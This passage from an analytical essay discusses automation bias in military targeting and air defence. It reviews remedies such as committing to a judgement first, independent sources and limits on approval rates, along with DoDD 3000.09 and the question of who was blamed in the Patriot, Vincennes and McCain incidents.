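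More information also adds clutter, and people learn to ignore warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. It was still unclear whether the changes worked when the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation the following April.

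A stronger measure for a target list would block an old entry until someone attached a recent image. This would delay many correct entries, and a person in a hurry could attach an image without studying it. But it would at least leave a record of what that person had available.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, and also tested making people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an armed force that chose software by user preference might reject the safer version.

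Recording an answer before seeing the machine's can make people too attached to their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer overall, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

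Before a planned strike on a building, an analyst could look at recent images and describe what the building seems to be before seeing the database's label. Someone who did this at Minab would have seen a football pitch and painted play areas without already believing that the site was a naval base. This safeguard is much harder to apply in air defence, where an operator with a minute to act might use much of it making that first judgement.

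### A source that does not share the mistake

A second reviewer who sees the same screen adds little because most of the possible errors occur before the information is displayed. If the computer labels an aircraft a missile, two careful people will both read "missile". They can catch each other's slips in reading or procedure, but neither can tell from the screen that the classification is false. Each may also check less because the other is there, which may be why a second crew member did not help in Skitka's follow-up experiment.

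A second machine may not be independent either, as with the Patriot batteries whose matching reports on the Hornet may have had a single cause. A useful test of independence is whether a single fault could have produced both answers. For an unidentified aircraft, a direct link to air traffic control would usually pass that test. For an old military site, a business directory or a recent photograph would also pass, provided nobody had used the old database to label it.

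Outside sources take time to consult and can also be wrong, and staff need a rule for what to do when two sources disagree. Secrecy also makes checking harder when the people who hold the second source aren't cleared to know about the operation.

One way to gain time is to put a machine at risk. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes analyst Larry Lewis's proposal for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed system moves closer to a possible threat instead of firing at once in self-defence. If the threat is real, the military may lose a drone. That risk is worth taking when nobody else is in danger, but if a Patriot battery waits to fire, the delay could endanger its crew and, usually, other people it is defending.

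### Limits on approvals

American medicine has a precedent for limiting how fast people review material. Under federal rules, a laboratory worker who examines cervical smears for cancer may screen no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread those 100 over at least eight hours, an average of 12.5 an hour. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name was reviewing names at a rate of 180 an hour.

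A military limit would have to be based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes ten minutes, each reviewer could approve at most six targets an hour. A headquarters with too few reviewers to get through its list would have to check the most important targets first and leave the rest for later. Commanders would no doubt resent the limit during a war, but it would show them how many reviewers they needed for the pace they had chosen.

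An officer who may approve only a certain number of targets in a given period could still glance at each name for 20 seconds and then wait, so it would be useful to add planted errors that test whether officers are checking. It is also uncertain whether such limits would reduce wrongful strikes, because evidence that people check poorly when rushed does not show that they check well when they have time. Limits make no sense for incoming missiles, because the enemy decides how many to fire.

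### The rule that a person must approve

Public debate has concentrated on a simpler safeguard, that a person must approve any use of lethal force. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It is less strict than many people assume, requiring that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that this standard does not require operators to be in constant control. The phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

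The directive also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is roughly what Patriot and Aegis do. No weapon had needed the review by March 2019, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An official told DefenseScoop that the process had since begun, but would not say more.

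The rule would have made little difference in most of the incidents, because a person had usually approved something. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates an officer entered fits that definition, even if the officer did not know there was a school there. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would at least bring programs like Maven into the debate about what the directive should require.

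Approval can also go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone attack on a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. If they do, they are relying on approval given for a situation that no longer exists.

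The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the danger to American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January memo had apparently removed the human-judgement requirement, but Just Security still treated the requirement as current policy in late July. The update was due in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

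O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price (2026) in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

### Approval at machine speed

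On 16 September 2026, five witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a congressional body that holds hearings but cannot pass legislation.

Human Rights Watch, which had a witness at the hearing, explained the reasoning most clearly in a briefing published in June. Software lets armed forces plan so many attacks so quickly that people may be unable to take meaningful precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is strong for planned strikes, because the attacker usually chooses the pace, but weaker for air defence, where the enemy chooses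 it.

The witnesses at the hearing came from two human rights groups, a governance institute, a think tank and a university, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Nobody represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a poor test of the case for moving faster.

### The case for faster automation

The case for automatic engagement is strongest against missiles, because a delayed response can be as deadly as a mistaken launch. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a rapid-fire gun that could engage missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. In automatic mode, it might have stopped at least one missile.

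A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second travels 15 kilometres while an operator spends ten seconds checking it. If ten missiles arrive together and one operator spends eight seconds on each, the operator doesn't get to the tenth for 72 seconds. More training won't remove that delay, and adding operators helps only if the system can divide the work between them.

A computer also applies the same criteria to every track, however tired the crew is. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation that is mostly about the risks, acknowledges that AI can process more information than any human team, and faster. People also make terrible mistakes that machines did not cause, as the crew of the Vincennes did while Aegis was recording the correct altitude. Delay in planning a strike can allow a mobile launcher to fire and escape.

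Critics of automation need to show that a human check prevents more deaths than it causes, and in a heavy missile attack it may well not. But the case for automation depends on there being little time, few friendly aircraft nearby and criteria that identify real missiles. The consistency of machines does not help if the criteria are bad, because every battery then makes the same mistake. The case also does not justify rushing a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years.

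Brookings reports that the US Army has since adopted a similar rule for Patriot. Operators may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This is sensible for ballistic missiles but more worrying for anti-radiation missiles, because the system classified the Tornado as one. The manual-mode rule depends on the system's classification, so it can't protect an aircraft that the system has misclassified as a missile.

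### Who took the blame

The armed forces treated the people closest to these disasters very differently.

| Incident | People on the spot | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No charges or discipline | No senior officer publicly blamed |
| Hornet, 2003 | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Central Command took no disciplinary action | The pilot's widow sued Raytheon |
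| Flight 655, 1988 | One officer received a censure, which the defence secretary had withdrawn; the captain later received a medal for his period in command | The United States paid the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without accepting legal liability |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the steering controls pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty | The Navy dismissed the admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet after a series of accidents |

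The harshest treatment therefore followed the McCain collision, where deference to a machine played the smallest part. This may reflect the Navy's tradition of holding captains responsible for almost everything that happens to their ships. Unlike the McCain's crew, the Patriot and Vincennes crews could also say that they had fired in self-defence during a war.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

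The McCain best fits the pattern of blame falling on the people nearest the accident, though only in part. A chief petty officer lost rank over training on a console that the Navy had bought without adequate instructions. But the captain had real authority and had ignored advice, and an admiral also lost his job.

The Patriot shootdowns mostly don't fit the pattern of blaming people who had little control over the system. Early rumours blamed the Tornado's dead crew, who had even less control over the Patriot than its operators did, but the RAF board cleared them. The Patriot's operators went unpunished, which was fair to them, but nobody else publicly answered for the rules and training behind the shootdowns. If an inquiry stops after clearing the operators, it can protect the organisation just as well as blaming them would.

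Some later descriptions place more of the responsibility on the operator. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings, the operator in the Hornet case approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". According to Hawley, however, nobody gave a final order to fire.

The Vincennes is a poor example of an operator being blamed for faulty equipment, because the main computer had the correct altitude and people passed on false reports. The separate IFF display misled a sailor, but he did not take the blame for it. Flight 752 may be a better example. In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile vehicle, while victims' families continued to demand that more senior officials face trial. Whether the commander was a scapegoat for faulty equipment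 depends partly on whether the disputed account of a misaligned radar is true.

A rule requiring human approval could create moral crumple zones. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Assigning responsibility this way is reasonable if the operator has the time and information to refuse, but if they are approving a name every 20 seconds, it mainly determines in advance who will be blamed.

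Holding operators responsible can still be a useful safeguard if they know about it beforehand. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants had instruments to check the aid against. An operator without them could be just as conscientious and still approve the wrong target.
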